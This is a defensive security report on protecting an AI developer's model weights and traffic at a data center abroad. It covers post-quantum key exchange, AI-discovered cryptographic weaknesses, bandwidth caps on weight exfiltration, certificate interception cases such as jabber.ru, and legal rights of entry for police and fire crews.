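An intelligence service can record encrypted traffic that it cannot read today and store it in case it can decrypt it later. Two computers set up an encrypted connection by running a key exchange, a short calculation that gives both the same secret even though a listener sees every message. They then use that secret with a symmetric cipher, usually AES, to encrypt the data. If the service later learns to undo the key exchange, it can recover the secret from the recording and read all the data encrypted with it.

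Until recently nearly every key exchange relied on RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break, though nobody has built one. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, which prove identity. These replacements are based on different mathematics and are called post-quantum. Most deployments are hybrid, combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve so that an attacker has to break both.

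Three durations determine whether a recording is worth keeping. Let *x* be how many years the data must stay secret, *y* how many years the operator will keep using a vulnerable key exchange, and *z* how many years until someone can break that key exchange. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will become readable while it still matters. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed this rule. Suppose the operator needs six months to switch, model weights lose most of their value within two years, and a diplomat's questions to a chatbot stay sensitive for 20. A break within two and a half years would expose weights that still matter, and a break within 20 years would expose conversations that are still sensitive. A recording of one transfer of the example site's weights fits on a disk that costs less than $100.

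GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figure that 73 percent of human connections to its network, one of the largest that websites use to deliver their pages, have post-quantum protection for key exchange. That protection may not extend to an operator's data center. Many companies put a service like Cloudflare between users and their servers, so the user's connection ends at Cloudflare and a separate one continues to the data center. According to Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026), the company has since September tested which key exchange methods its customers' servers support and preferred post-quantum ones where it can. If the operator's servers do not support them, the connection that crosses the host's carriers is the weaker of the two.

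### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Until 2026, most planners assumed that *z* depended on quantum computers. AI models have since begun to find weaknesses that attackers may be able to exploit with ordinary computers.

On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two results from its Claude Mythos Preview model. One is an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. The other speeds up a known attack on a shortened form of AES. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the HAWK work took about 60 hours, and the AES attack applies to a seven-round version of AES-128, which normally has ten rounds. Neither result affected a system in use.

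The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers keys. Subtle speedups like the AES result are much harder to check.

Breaking HAWK would not have helped a host read recorded traffic, because a broken signature scheme lets an attacker impersonate someone but does not reveal old secrets. The cost of the work matters more. Anthropic put the usage bill at about $100,000, well within the $1 million that RAND assigns to an OC3 operation. A mid-level service with a strong enough model could afford many such attempts, though it would still have to pick a target that turned out to be weak.

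The concern moved to cryptographic methods in daily use on December 2, when the NSA urged owners of US national security systems to switch faster to post-quantum methods, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The agency did not say which methods were weakened. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He bases this on a list of algorithms that organizations should look for in their systems, which covers the common 256-bit curves by implication but leaves out RSA and a larger curve, P-384.

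Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, trusts Valsorda's judgment but is less confident about what the list implies. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

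In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses had always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years ahead of plan. Cloudflare (2026) brought its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027.

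US agencies said that the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda thinks this wording could describe an attack that works but costs so much that few organizations can run it. Such an attack would still threaten an operator on foreign soil, since the organizations that can pay for it are mostly states, and the host may already hold recordings of the operator's traffic. Because the attack has always been possible, an intelligence service may also have found it earlier and kept it secret.

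Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic had published other work days earlier on the mathematics behind the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company said the method was not a practical break, but that it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run.

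The operator should therefore move every connection that crosses the host's cables to hybrid key exchange, starting with those that carry weights and keys. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) urges website owners to adopt it too. Switching does not protect traffic that the host has already recorded, so the operator should also replace any long-lived password or key that it ever sent over a connection without hybrid key exchange.

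The operator can better protect traffic between its own sites because it controls both ends. A courier can carry a random 32-byte key to each site, and the devices can mix it into every key exchange. An attacker would then have to break the post-quantum method and steal the carried key. Relying on the carried key alone would be dangerous, because a thief who copied it years later could decrypt all previously recorded traffic.

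### Separate networks and two encryptors

Stronger encryption algorithms do not protect against a flaw in the device that runs them. A link encryptor is a computer always connected to the host's network, so the host can send it any malformed traffic it chooses. In early 2024, hackers exploited flaws in remote-access devices made by the American company Ivanti, and the US government's cybersecurity agency was among the victims.

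The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows no link between outside networks and the network used for developing, training and internally using protected models. Within that network, machines that handle the weights sit in Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single facility, runs only signed, approved software, and has no direct network line to any other enclave. Offices and other data centers can join the wider SL5 network over encrypted lines.

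Every such line passes through at least two encryptors from different manufacturers. The second encrypts the first one's output, so a flaw in one device exposes only ciphertext. If a service had a 10 percent chance of having a way into any given model of encryptor, and the two were independent, its chance of having a way into both would be 1 percent.

Two encryption devices from different manufacturers may not be independent. Their firmware differs, but they may use the same elliptic curve for key exchange, in which case one mathematical discovery would break the encryption on both. After December 2026, an operator should also make the two devices rely on different key-exchange methods. The devices may pass through the same customs warehouse too, where one team could alter both. Because the devices are few and small, the operator can X-ray every one and take some apart.

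This design suits a training site better than one that serves the public, since a chatbot has to accept questions from outside. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility that could answer users' requests and withstand attacks by the strongest states. The facility would rely on strict partitions and data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. RAND judges that such sites could be built now with proven technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them impractical for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

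### What a bandwidth cap buys

Thiergart and colleagues add hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The limit holds even if an intruder has undetected control of every server behind it. The minimum time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the maximum rate, and the example site's 1-terabyte model has 8 trillion bits.

| Outbound rate | Time to send 1 terabyte |
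|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Traffic into the enclave needs no such limit, so new models can still arrive quickly. The cap also has to account for compression, because a thief who rounded the weights to half their precision would need 46 days at the lowest rate to copy them out and might still have a useful model.

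The draft does not set the limit, and the right figure depends on how much the site has to send. Suppose 1,000 of the example site's servers hold the weights, and each writes 10,000 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token. Together they produce 320 megabits of text per second. A cap high enough for all of that text would also let an intruder send out the weights in about 7 hours. Capping each rack separately does not help against an intruder who controls all the racks and sends a different part of the file from each. If 90 percent of the tokens are the model's hidden reasoning and stay inside, the cap can fall to 32 megabits per second, and the theft takes nearly three days. The draft suggests this among several ways to save bandwidth, and warns that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary.

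A cap therefore delays theft of the weights by hours or days at a busy public service, and can delay it by months at a site that runs a few research jobs. The delay helps only if somebody is watching. An intruder who hid the weights inside ordinary-looking answers would have to share the cap with real traffic, which would give the operator a better chance of noticing.

The cap limits only data sent over cables, so it does not stop someone from carrying a disk out. A worker who takes five minutes to carry out a 1-terabyte memory card moves data at about 27 gigabits per second, thousands of times faster than a strict cap allows. Because the cap makes theft over the network so slow, an intelligence service that can recruit local workers would probably have one of them carry the data out instead.

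### Long-distance links and physical transport

The draft leaves open whether encryptors can secure long-distance lines. The question matters most for a site abroad, which depends on those lines. For enclaves, the draft already requires transfers above the cap to travel on encrypted drives.

A courier who delivers 100 terabytes door to door in 24 hours averages more than 9 gigabits per second. Moving a finished model this way delays the operator by a day. Training one model across several countries by courier is much harder, because the sites normally exchange updates continually. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by drive as a speculative possibility and accept that the rule might make distributed training infeasible.

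Moving weights on drives exposes them to customs again, since an officer who opens the bag can copy the drives. The copy is useless without the key, which should travel separately and only after the drive has arrived. If the operator never sends weights over the host's cables, the carrier cannot record them, and the cable route to the weights is nearly closed. If the weights are sent through two sound encryptors with post-quantum key exchange, it is safer to rate the route "narrowed", given the doubt expressed in the draft.

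### When the host cuts or slows the line

Even if traffic is encrypted, a host state can order carriers not to deliver it. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to shut down, and about 93 percent of the country's networks disappeared from the global internet within an hour or so. A host can also target a single service, as Russia did in March 2021 when it slowed Twitter nationwide using equipment that a 2019 law had required carriers to install.

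Links can also slow down by accident. Cable breaks in the Red Sea in September 2025 delayed Microsoft's cloud traffic through the Middle East, and cable experts suspected a ship's anchor. An operator whose connection slows will often be unable to tell whether the cause is an accident or pressure from the host state.

A degraded link can help a spy if staff respond by switching to a backup line with weaker protection. Encryptors should therefore stop all traffic when they fail, although this makes it easier for the host to halt the site. The SL5 draft does not yet specify how to provide spare encryptors. Using two carriers gives less protection than it seems to if their fibers share a duct or a landing station, so the operator should ask for maps of both routes before signing. A satellite link avoids the ducts, but the ground terminal usually needs a license from the host.

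Cutting the line also blocks the operator's remote commands, so an operator that plans to erase its keys from abroad during a seizure may find that the host has already disconnected the site. The operator can instead have the servers erase the keys to the model weights after a set time, say 24 hours, unless a signed renewal arrives from abroad. The renewal is a few hundred bytes and could travel over any surviving connection. But the host could then stop the site's work by blocking every connection for a day, so the operator has to choose how long an outage to tolerate before the servers erase the keys.

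## Routing, domain names and certificates under host control

Encryption on the host's cables protects data only if the sender is connected to the intended machine. In a man-in-the-middle attack, a carrier can answer in the site's place, set up one encrypted connection with the customer and another with the real server, and read or change everything that passes between them. On a public chatbot, this exposes questions, answers and login details. On the operator's own links, it could expose model weights or the commands staff send to the servers.

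### How a connection finds and checks a server

When a customer in the host state opens the chatbot at chat.example.com, the customer's device asks a resolver, a lookup server that the customer's internet provider usually runs, for the site's numeric address. A server at the top of the domain name system directs the resolver to the registry for .com, which directs it to the operator's name servers, and those give the address. The system dates from the 1980s and originally had no protection against forged answers. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), about 60 percent of the queries to its public resolver still arrive unencrypted, so anyone along the way could read them and alter the replies.

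Routers then pass the data from network to network toward that address. Each network announces to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can reach, and routers follow the announcement for the smallest block containing the address. The protocol, BGP, does not check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom announced a small block of YouTube's addresses to cut off access to the site within Pakistan. The announcement leaked abroad, and much of the world could not reach YouTube for about two hours.

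At the end of the route, the server has to prove that it is chat.example.com. It presents a certificate, a file that ties the name to a public key, and signs part of the exchange with the matching private key. The customer's device accepts the certificate if a certificate authority on the list built into its browser or operating system has signed it. These lists include authorities from many countries, and nearly all of those authorities can issue a certificate for any name.

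Certificates are supposed to expose an impostor even when the name lookup or the route has been compromised. The host state can interfere with the lookup and the route, and it may also have a certificate authority in its territory.

### How control of the path yields a valid certificate

Certificate authorities usually check automatically that an applicant controls the domain. The authority asks the applicant to publish a random value on the website or in the domain's records, then fetches it. *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security* (Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2020) explains that an attacker who redirects the fetch can supply the value himself. A Princeton team demonstrated this with false routing announcements. In *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers set the rules for certificates, cites two attacks in which criminals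 impersonated websites this way, both against cryptocurrency services.

The carrier that connects a data center can obtain a certificate for a domain hosted there without announcing a false route. The certificate authority's validation request arrives on the carrier's own line, and equipment in the carrier's building can answer it before it reaches the server. The resulting certificate is technically valid, so customers get no warning.

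### The jabber.ru interception

Somebody appears to have done this in Germany in 2023 to jabber.ru, the largest Russian service using XMPP, an open messaging protocol. Its users ranged from technology enthusiasts to cybercriminals. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that the administrators had moved the service to Germany to avoid Russian surveillance. They rented servers there from the German company Hetzner and from Linode, which belongs to the American company Akamai.

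In October 2023 an administrator of a Russian XMPP messaging service received a notice that a certificate had expired, but found no expired certificate on the server. It appeared only to people connecting from outside, on port 5222, which the service's users connected to. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023), published on October 20 by a pseudonymous anti-censorship researcher who had joined the investigation, described an interceptor in front of the service's servers at both hosting companies. Whoever ran it had obtained several certificates for the service from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues them free and automatically, and had let one lapse. The investigators found no sign of a break-in on the servers and concluded that someone had configured the hosting companies' networks to redirect the traffic.

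The connections the servers had been receiving differed from the ones users sent in their port numbers, their hop count and the encryption methods offered in the opening message, according to *Der Angriff auf jabber.ru und was wir dagegen tun können* (Gultsch, 2023), slides by a developer of XMPP software. Traffic on two other ports, including the one for remote administration, passed through one extra hop, apparently without being decrypted.

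The investigators confirmed 90 days of interception and suspected it had lasted up to six months, from April 18 to October 19. During that time the interceptor could act as any user who logged in, without knowing the password. It could download contact lists and unencrypted message history, and send or change messages. ValdikSS advised users to treat everything they had sent over the service in that period as compromised.

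Nobody has publicly confirmed who did it. ValdikSS believed it was "lawful interception Hetzner and Linode were forced to setup". The main alternative, which ValdikSS thought much less likely, was that an intruder had broken into both companies' internal networks to reach one customer. Hugo Landau, who wrote an internet standard for limiting who can obtain certificates, also thought the German state was probably responsible (*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*). Hetzner, Linode and Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, had not answered The Record's questions when it published its story. A company under a lawful order would probably have to keep quiet, so the companies' silence is only weak evidence for the theory. Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023), from a team that runs a similar service and also rents from Hetzner, calls the culprit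 and motive unclear. Gultsch warns that the whole episode could be a fabrication, though a detailed one with no obvious purpose.

For an operator, the uncertainty about who intercepted jabber.ru's traffic matters less than the method, which requires only a position on the line. Even an operator that owns its building connects it through a carrier the host state licenses, and that carrier's equipment can occupy the same position.

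### Breaking into an authority or adding one

An interceptor that cannot pass a certificate authority's check may attack the authority. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. The security firm Fox-IT found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had received the false Google certificate. Using it on that scale required control over Iranian traffic, which pointed to the state. But a hacker claimed sole responsibility, and nobody has proved a government role.

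DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion in July and kept it secret. The attack became public in late August because an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys allowed to certify Google's sites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. A host state can therefore exploit a certificate authority in a country where it has no legal power.

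A host state could also order a local certificate authority to issue a false certificate. Participants in a Let's Encrypt forum discussion, *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, disagreed about how likely this is. One expected governments to try it. Another replied that it would attract too much attention, because browsers reject certificates missing from public logs and an authority caught breaking the rules faces serious consequences. But that risk falls on the authority, and an intelligence service may not care much about a small company's future.

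States can also add their own certificate authority to people's devices. In July 2019, carriers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government certificate that would have let the state read their encrypted traffic, and the main browsers blocked it the next month. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) describes a covert version, in which a Russian group intercepts the connections of foreign embassies in Moscow and delivers malware that can install such a certificate. The campaign has run since at least 2024, and Microsoft considers organizations that rely on local internet providers particularly exposed. The US cybersecurity agency places the group inside the FSB, Russia's security service, according to The Record.

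An engineer who lives near the data center and works from home on a laptop is in much the same position as those diplomats. The laptop should send all its traffic through the operator's own encrypted tunnel and take software only from the operator. If malware adds a certificate to a device, that certificate doesn't appear in any public log, and the rules for certificate authorities don't apply to it.

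### Testing the defenses against the jabber.ru facts

Five defenses protect public certificates, and the jabber.ru interception separates them fairly cleanly.

| Defense | What it does | Effect on the jabber.ru interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Signed routing records | Let networks reject an announcement from a network with no right to the addresses | None, because the traffic took its normal route |
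| Checks from several locations | Make an attacker fool several paths at once | None, because every path ended at the interceptor |
| Public certificate logs | Show domain owners which certificates exist | Early discovery, if anyone had been watching |
| Domain records that limit issuance | Name the authority and account that may obtain certificates | Would have refused the certificates, if the records were safe from forgery |
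| Signed domain names | Let authorities detect forged domain records | None alone, but they protect the issuance limits |

**Signed routing records.** The holder of a block of IP addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce it. Networks that check these records drop false announcements, which would help against a distant attacker trying to divert the site's traffic. According to the CA/Browser Forum's 2024 ballot, local attacks that announce a block of the same size as the real one remain a threat. The records also don't constrain the host state's carriers, which can send their customers' traffic wherever they like inside their own networks.

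Let's Encrypt began checking control of domains from several locations in February 2020, so these checks were already running when the jabber.ru interceptor applied for certificates. At first, an attacker had to falsify the check from Let's Encrypt's own data center and at least two of three remote checks. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* now requires all public certificate authorities to check from several locations. They have had to use four remote locations since June 15, 2026, and must use five from December 15. The locations must be at least 500 kilometers apart, and no more than one of the five may fail to confirm the result. These checks make false routes much harder to exploit. But the paths from Virginia, Singapore and Frankfurt all converge on the last stretch of fiber to the server, and whoever controls that stretch can answer every check correctly, however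 many locations are used.

**Public certificate logs.** After the DigiNotar hack, engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a set of public certificate logs. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it. A domain's owner can search the logs for certificates it never requested. An alert on the first false jabber.ru certificate could have exposed the interception months before an expired certificate did.

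Monitoring certificate logs is hard, even for experts. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public resolver. Cloudflare runs a log-monitoring service for its customers, yet it missed all 12 because its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses and it had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review by hand. When outsiders reported the problem in September 2025, Cloudflare twice misrouted the report. Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Cloudflare has since stopped emailing customers about certificates it issued for them, so that the remaining alerts are worth reading. An operator should likewise compare the logs automatically with its own list of requests and alert staff only to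 the mismatches.

The logs also have a gap that matters a great deal for AI services. The rules do not require authorities to log every certificate, and Landau points out that most software other than browsers never checks whether a certificate was logged. Many of an AI company's business customers call the model directly from their own programs, and an unlogged certificate would probably work against those programs.

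Shorter certificate lifetimes make certificate transparency logs more useful. Since March 2026 a public certificate can last at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. The suspected 184 days of interception at jabber.ru would fit within a single 200-day certificate. Under the 47-day limit, the interceptor would need at least four certificates, each of which would add a log entry, and could forget to renew one in time.

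A domain's owner can publish a record, called CAA, naming the authorities that may issue certificates for it. Authorities have had to obey these records since September 2017. A basic record naming Let's Encrypt would not have helped jabber.ru, because the interceptor used Let's Encrypt too. Landau's extension lets the record also specify the owner's account with the authority and the type of check the authority may use. The owner proves control of the account with a private key. The authority then refuses an interceptor with a different account, even one that controls the whole path to the server.

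Let's Encrypt had supported these additions since December 2022, four months before the suspected start of the interception, and Landau concludes that they would have prevented it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026) requires every public authority to honor them from March 15, 2027. Until then, an operator should name only an authority that already honors them. It should also allow only checks made through the domain's records, because an interceptor in front of a web server can answer any check sent to that server. Ristić (2026), in *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*, gives an example of a single record that specifies the authority, the account and the permitted type of check.

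An authority may rely on one successful check for up to 200 days, so an interceptor that controlled the path for an afternoon could keep getting new certificates for months. Strict limits in the record also prevent this, because authorities consult the record again before they issue a certificate. The operator still has to ask the authority to revoke any certificates the interceptor already obtained.

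**Signed domain names.** Issuance limits offer little protection if the interceptor can forge the record when the certificate authority looks it up. With DNSSEC, each level of the domain name system signs the key of the level below, so a forged record fails the check. Since March 15, 2026, certificate authorities have had to make this check and may not treat a failure as permission to issue. Ristić mentions a recent case in which attackers took over the domain records of a web gateway called eth.limo, and DNSSEC caused visitors to see an error message instead of a phishing site.

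When an operator signs its DNS records, the weak points are the signing key and the registry. The operator can sign the records itself and give the company hosting its name servers only the finished signatures, so an order to that company yields nothing useful. The registry can still replace the domain's key, and a host state can give orders to the registry for its own country's domain ending. A service that runs in Abu Dhabi should therefore not depend on a .ae name. Landau also recommends spreading the registry, name servers, certificate authority and hosting over countries that rarely cooperate, but warns that no one can count on it. Anyone who regularly looks up the key at the registry can see that it has been replaced, but few people check. Signing errors can also cause outages. On May 5, 2026, a fault at the German registry made .de names fail for resolvers that check signatures.

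### The operator's own links

The operator does not need public certificate authorities for links between its own sites. Staff create a key pair for each encryptor in a trusted building, load the public key into the device at the other end, and send the devices or keys by courier. Each encryptor then accepts only the key that staff loaded in advance, so even a valid certificate from a public authority does not help an interceptor. If there are too many devices to pair by hand, the operator can run a private certificate authority on an offline machine abroad.

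An encrypted link is vulnerable when a failed encryptor is replaced, because the quickest repair is to accept a new key over the phone or by email. The host can create this situation by cutting the line and offering help. Remote-administration software makes it easy to accept an unverified key, because it commonly lets the user continue after showing an unfamiliar one. The operator should keep a spare encryptor at each site with its keys already loaded, and otherwise wait for a courier.

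Fixed keys also let an operator move its own links to post-quantum signatures without waiting for browsers. Public certificates still rely on RSA or elliptic curves, the methods that came under suspicion in December 2026. If a service can calculate a site's private key from its public key, it can impersonate the site using the site's genuine certificate. No authority has to issue a new one, so nothing unusual appears in the logs. Cloudflare has begun supporting post-quantum signatures for connections to its customers' servers, but public websites are still waiting for a new certificate format that Cloudflare is testing with Chrome.

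If the operator fixes authentication keys in advance and uses post-quantum signatures, a host service cannot obtain weights or keys from the operator's own links by impersonating an endpoint. It could still do so by exploiting a flaw in the encryptor or stealing the encryptor's private key.

### Links to public customers

The public cannot receive keys by courier, but the operator can choose where its public address is. Customers could connect to a small group of servers in another country, which would pass requests to the data center over the operator's private links. The host's carriers would then no longer be on the path to the machine that proves the operator's identity. The checks from several locations would work again, because they would reach the foreign servers without crossing the host's network. For customers near the data center, this adds perhaps a tenth of a second, which a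 chatbot user would hardly notice. A host that requires user data to stay in the country may forbid this arrangement.

Landau advises against renting this front layer from a company such as Cloudflare, because the company could read the traffic passing through it. An AI developer with offices in several countries can run this layer itself.

The operator controls its phone app, so it can build its public keys into the app, along with a spare in case it loses one. A built-in list like this exposed the DigiNotar certificates. Business customers can do the same in their programs, but they also need a better way to log in. Many AI services identify a business customer by a secret string sent with each request, and an interceptor that reads the string once can use it from anywhere. With channel binding, the client instead proves that it knows the secret and ties the proof to the encrypted connection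 it is using. An interceptor has one connection to the client and another to the server, and their properties differ, so the login fails even if the interceptor's certificate is valid. Snikket calls this the "ultimate protection" against attacks like the one on jabber.ru. Gultsch adds that one variant, which ties the proof only to the certificate, does not protect against a stolen certificate.

A host state that controls routing, domain names or certificates can intercept public customers' connections to read their data or alter the answers they receive. The operator can make this harder if it limits who may issue its certificates, signs its DNS records and monitors certificate logs together. These measures do not protect customers whose phone or computer trusts a certificate the state has installed, unless the operator's app checks for the operator's own keys. The weights do not travel over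 these connections, so interception does not yield a copy of the model as long as staff never administer the servers through the public address.

### Signs that should raise an alarm

The jabber.ru administrators found the interception because the interceptor was careless. An operator that looks for the following signs has a chance against a more careful one:

- A public log shows a certificate that no one at the company requested.
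- Customers see a certificate or key that differs from the one installed on the server.
- Connections reach the server with port numbers, hop counts or encryption offers that differ from what a test client sent.
- The path to the server gains a hop, or the hardware address of the next router changes. Unredacted's *What we're doing in response to the jabber.ru MITM attack*, from another provider of the same kind of service, describes plans to monitor that address automatically.
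- The network link drops for a few seconds with no announced maintenance, as it would if someone inserted equipment.
- The signing key that the registry lists for the domain changes, or another network announces the site's addresses.
- An encryptor on a private link reports an unknown key, or logins with channel binding suddenly fail.

A careful interceptor will try to recognize test connections and not intercept them. Landau suggests testing through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and using the same software as real users. For a chatbot, the best test is probably to connect from an ordinary phone on a local mobile contract held by someone with no known link to the company. Even that misses an interceptor that targets only a few people, such as the staff of one embassy, so customers who might be targeted this way need a client that checks the server's key on every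 connection.

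## Guards, police, inspectors and fire crews at the door

Tapping a data center's line does not require going near the building, but attaching a device to a server or removing a disk requires getting inside. The host state can send several kinds of visitors who have a right of entry, and it also licenses the guards who work at the gate on ordinary days.

### Local guards and escorted visitors

Private guards usually need a license from the host state. Dubai's Security Industry Regulatory Agency licenses guards and approves the camera systems that many businesses have to install. In Germany, the domestic intelligence service helps vet some categories of guards. A host service can therefore find out who works each shift, and perhaps influence who gets hired. It can also ask a guard questions, such as which nights only one technician is on duty, and the guard may believe he is helping with a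 routine police inquiry.

Bringing guards from the operator's home country reduces this risk but does not remove it. In 1987 a US court-martial convicted Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the embassy in Moscow, of spying for the Soviet Union. A Soviet woman who worked at the embassy had started a relationship with him, then introduced him to a KGB officer. Foreign guards also need residence permits, and few host states let a foreign company's guards carry weapons or detain people.

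The operator has more control over what a guard can give away than over who tries to recruit him. Local guards can watch the fence, the gate and the parking lot without having badges for the inner doors or seeing camera footage from the server rooms. The operator's own staff control the inner doors.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues defines five levels of staff vetting. Only people at the highest level, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians and employees one level lower, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and someone must log what they do. Each entrance must have a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person following the first.

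Keeping two people in one zone around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or about 11 full-time employees after allowing for leave and illness. Vetting them is harder than paying them. The draft describes its vetting levels as the best a private company can do without government clearances, and leaves open whether that is enough.

The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the US government's manual for SCIFs, allows automatic door controls to admit an unauthorized person at most once in 10,000 attempts and refuse an authorized one at most once in 1,000. At a site with 500 entries a day, a system that barely met this standard would wrongly refuse someone about every other day. Staff have to identify each refused person properly, because a guard who gets used to waving colleagues through will eventually admit someone unauthorized.

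### Alarms when the police may be helping the intruder

An intrusion alarm protects a room only if someone arrives before the intruder has finished. The SL5 draft uses the response times in the SCIF rules, which are five minutes where protected material lies in the open and 15 minutes where staff have locked it in approved containers. A hall of running servers resembles the first case, since the machines hold readable weights. A police car averaging 50 kilometers an hour covers about 4 kilometers in five minutes, so in practice the responders have to be on the grounds or very close by.

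The SCIF rules also rely on responders being on the defender's side. Every SCIF outside the United States needs at least one extra layer of protection, such as a compound with a "dedicated response force of U.S. persons". Temporary SCIFs need American guards with Secret clearances whenever they are in use. A private company that connects its alarm to the local police station has no comparable guards or response force.

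If an intruder needs 12 minutes from the first alarm to get through the inner door and open a rack, a response team must arrive within that time to stop him. If the host's intelligence service sent him, it can arrange for the police patrol to come late, or put its own officer in the car. Even an honest patrol has a reason to walk through the building, see where the sensors are and take the camera recordings as evidence, so a quick police response can leave the operator worse off than a slow one.

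The alarm is still useful if it reaches someone who can protect the data from a distance. Sensors and cameras should report to a duty officer in another country over two separate connections. They should also send a signed all-clear message every minute, so that a missing message counts as an alarm. The duty officer cannot physically stop an intruder, but within seconds she can erase the encryption keys in the room he is entering.

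The site also needs its own staff to check the room and record what they find. Keeping four of them on duty around the clock takes about 22 employees. Those 22 and the 11 in the Red Zone would together cost about $5 million a year, at a guess of $150,000 each. That is less than 0.2 percent of the price of the example site's servers.

The police will still have to respond to ordinary burglaries. The operator's team should check the building first, meet the officers at the outer door, give them a copy of the recording, and keep the original abroad.

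### Who may enter, watch and take equipment

Fire inspectors, emergency crews and police with a warrant are harder to turn away. Their powers differ among three countries that host many data centers.

| Host | Routine fire inspection | Fire or other emergency | Police search | Who may watch the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Inspectors may enter but not by force; obstructing them is an offense | Firefighters may break in without the occupier's consent | Usually needs a magistrate's warrant, but not to save a life or prevent serious damage to property | The occupier gets a copy of the warrant and can usually ask someone to witness the search |
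| Germany | State fire laws let inspectors into business premises, normally in working hours | Crews may enter without a court order, and occupiers must tolerate it | A judge orders it; prosecutors or police may do so if waiting would endanger its success | The occupier; if no judge or prosecutor attends, outside witnesses should, where possible |
| United States | If the occupier refuses, the inspector needs a warrant | Crews need no warrant to enter a burning building | Usually needs a judge's warrant, with exceptions for emergencies | No general right to watch; officers leave a list of what they took |

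The American rule on inspections comes from a 1967 Supreme Court case won by the owner of a locked Seattle warehouse, who had refused to let in a fire inspector who had no warrant. But inspectors can get such a warrant without suspecting that particular building, so refusing entry delays them by a few days at most. In all three countries, the operator can ask for identification, phone the fire authority to confirm it, and have staff accompany the inspector, who needs to see exits, wiring and extinguishers but seldom has a reason to touch a server.

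Firefighters can go almost anywhere during a fire. English law lets authorized firefighters do whatever they reasonably believe is necessary to put out a fire. American crews may stay for a reasonable time afterwards to look for the cause, though investigators who return later for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant.

Fire crews may be able to get in without breaking anything. German fire services commonly require buildings whose alarms are connected to them to have a key safe at the entrance that unlocks when the alarm goes off, and American fire codes provide for similar boxes. Under the SCIF manual, managers should avoid pass keys unless fire codes require them, and should then keep them under the control of cleared staff. An operator cannot keep that control over a key the fire service can reach. It can ask the fire authority to accept a box whose key opens only the outer building,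 provided that staff are always there to open the inner doors.

Exit doors usually have to unlock when the fire alarm sounds. They should unlock only from the inside, so that an alarm cannot let someone in the corridor into the server rooms.

English and American rules let police take storage devices away and search them later. In Germany, officers searching a computer may also search remote storage that the computer can access, if they might otherwise lose the data. A terminal in the host country should therefore have no standing access to files at headquarters.

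Officers may also take far more than they came for. In June 2011, FBI agents removed equipment that DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company, kept in a Virginia data center. The company said the agents were after one customer but took machines that served dozens. It told another customer that it could not check whether his server had been taken.

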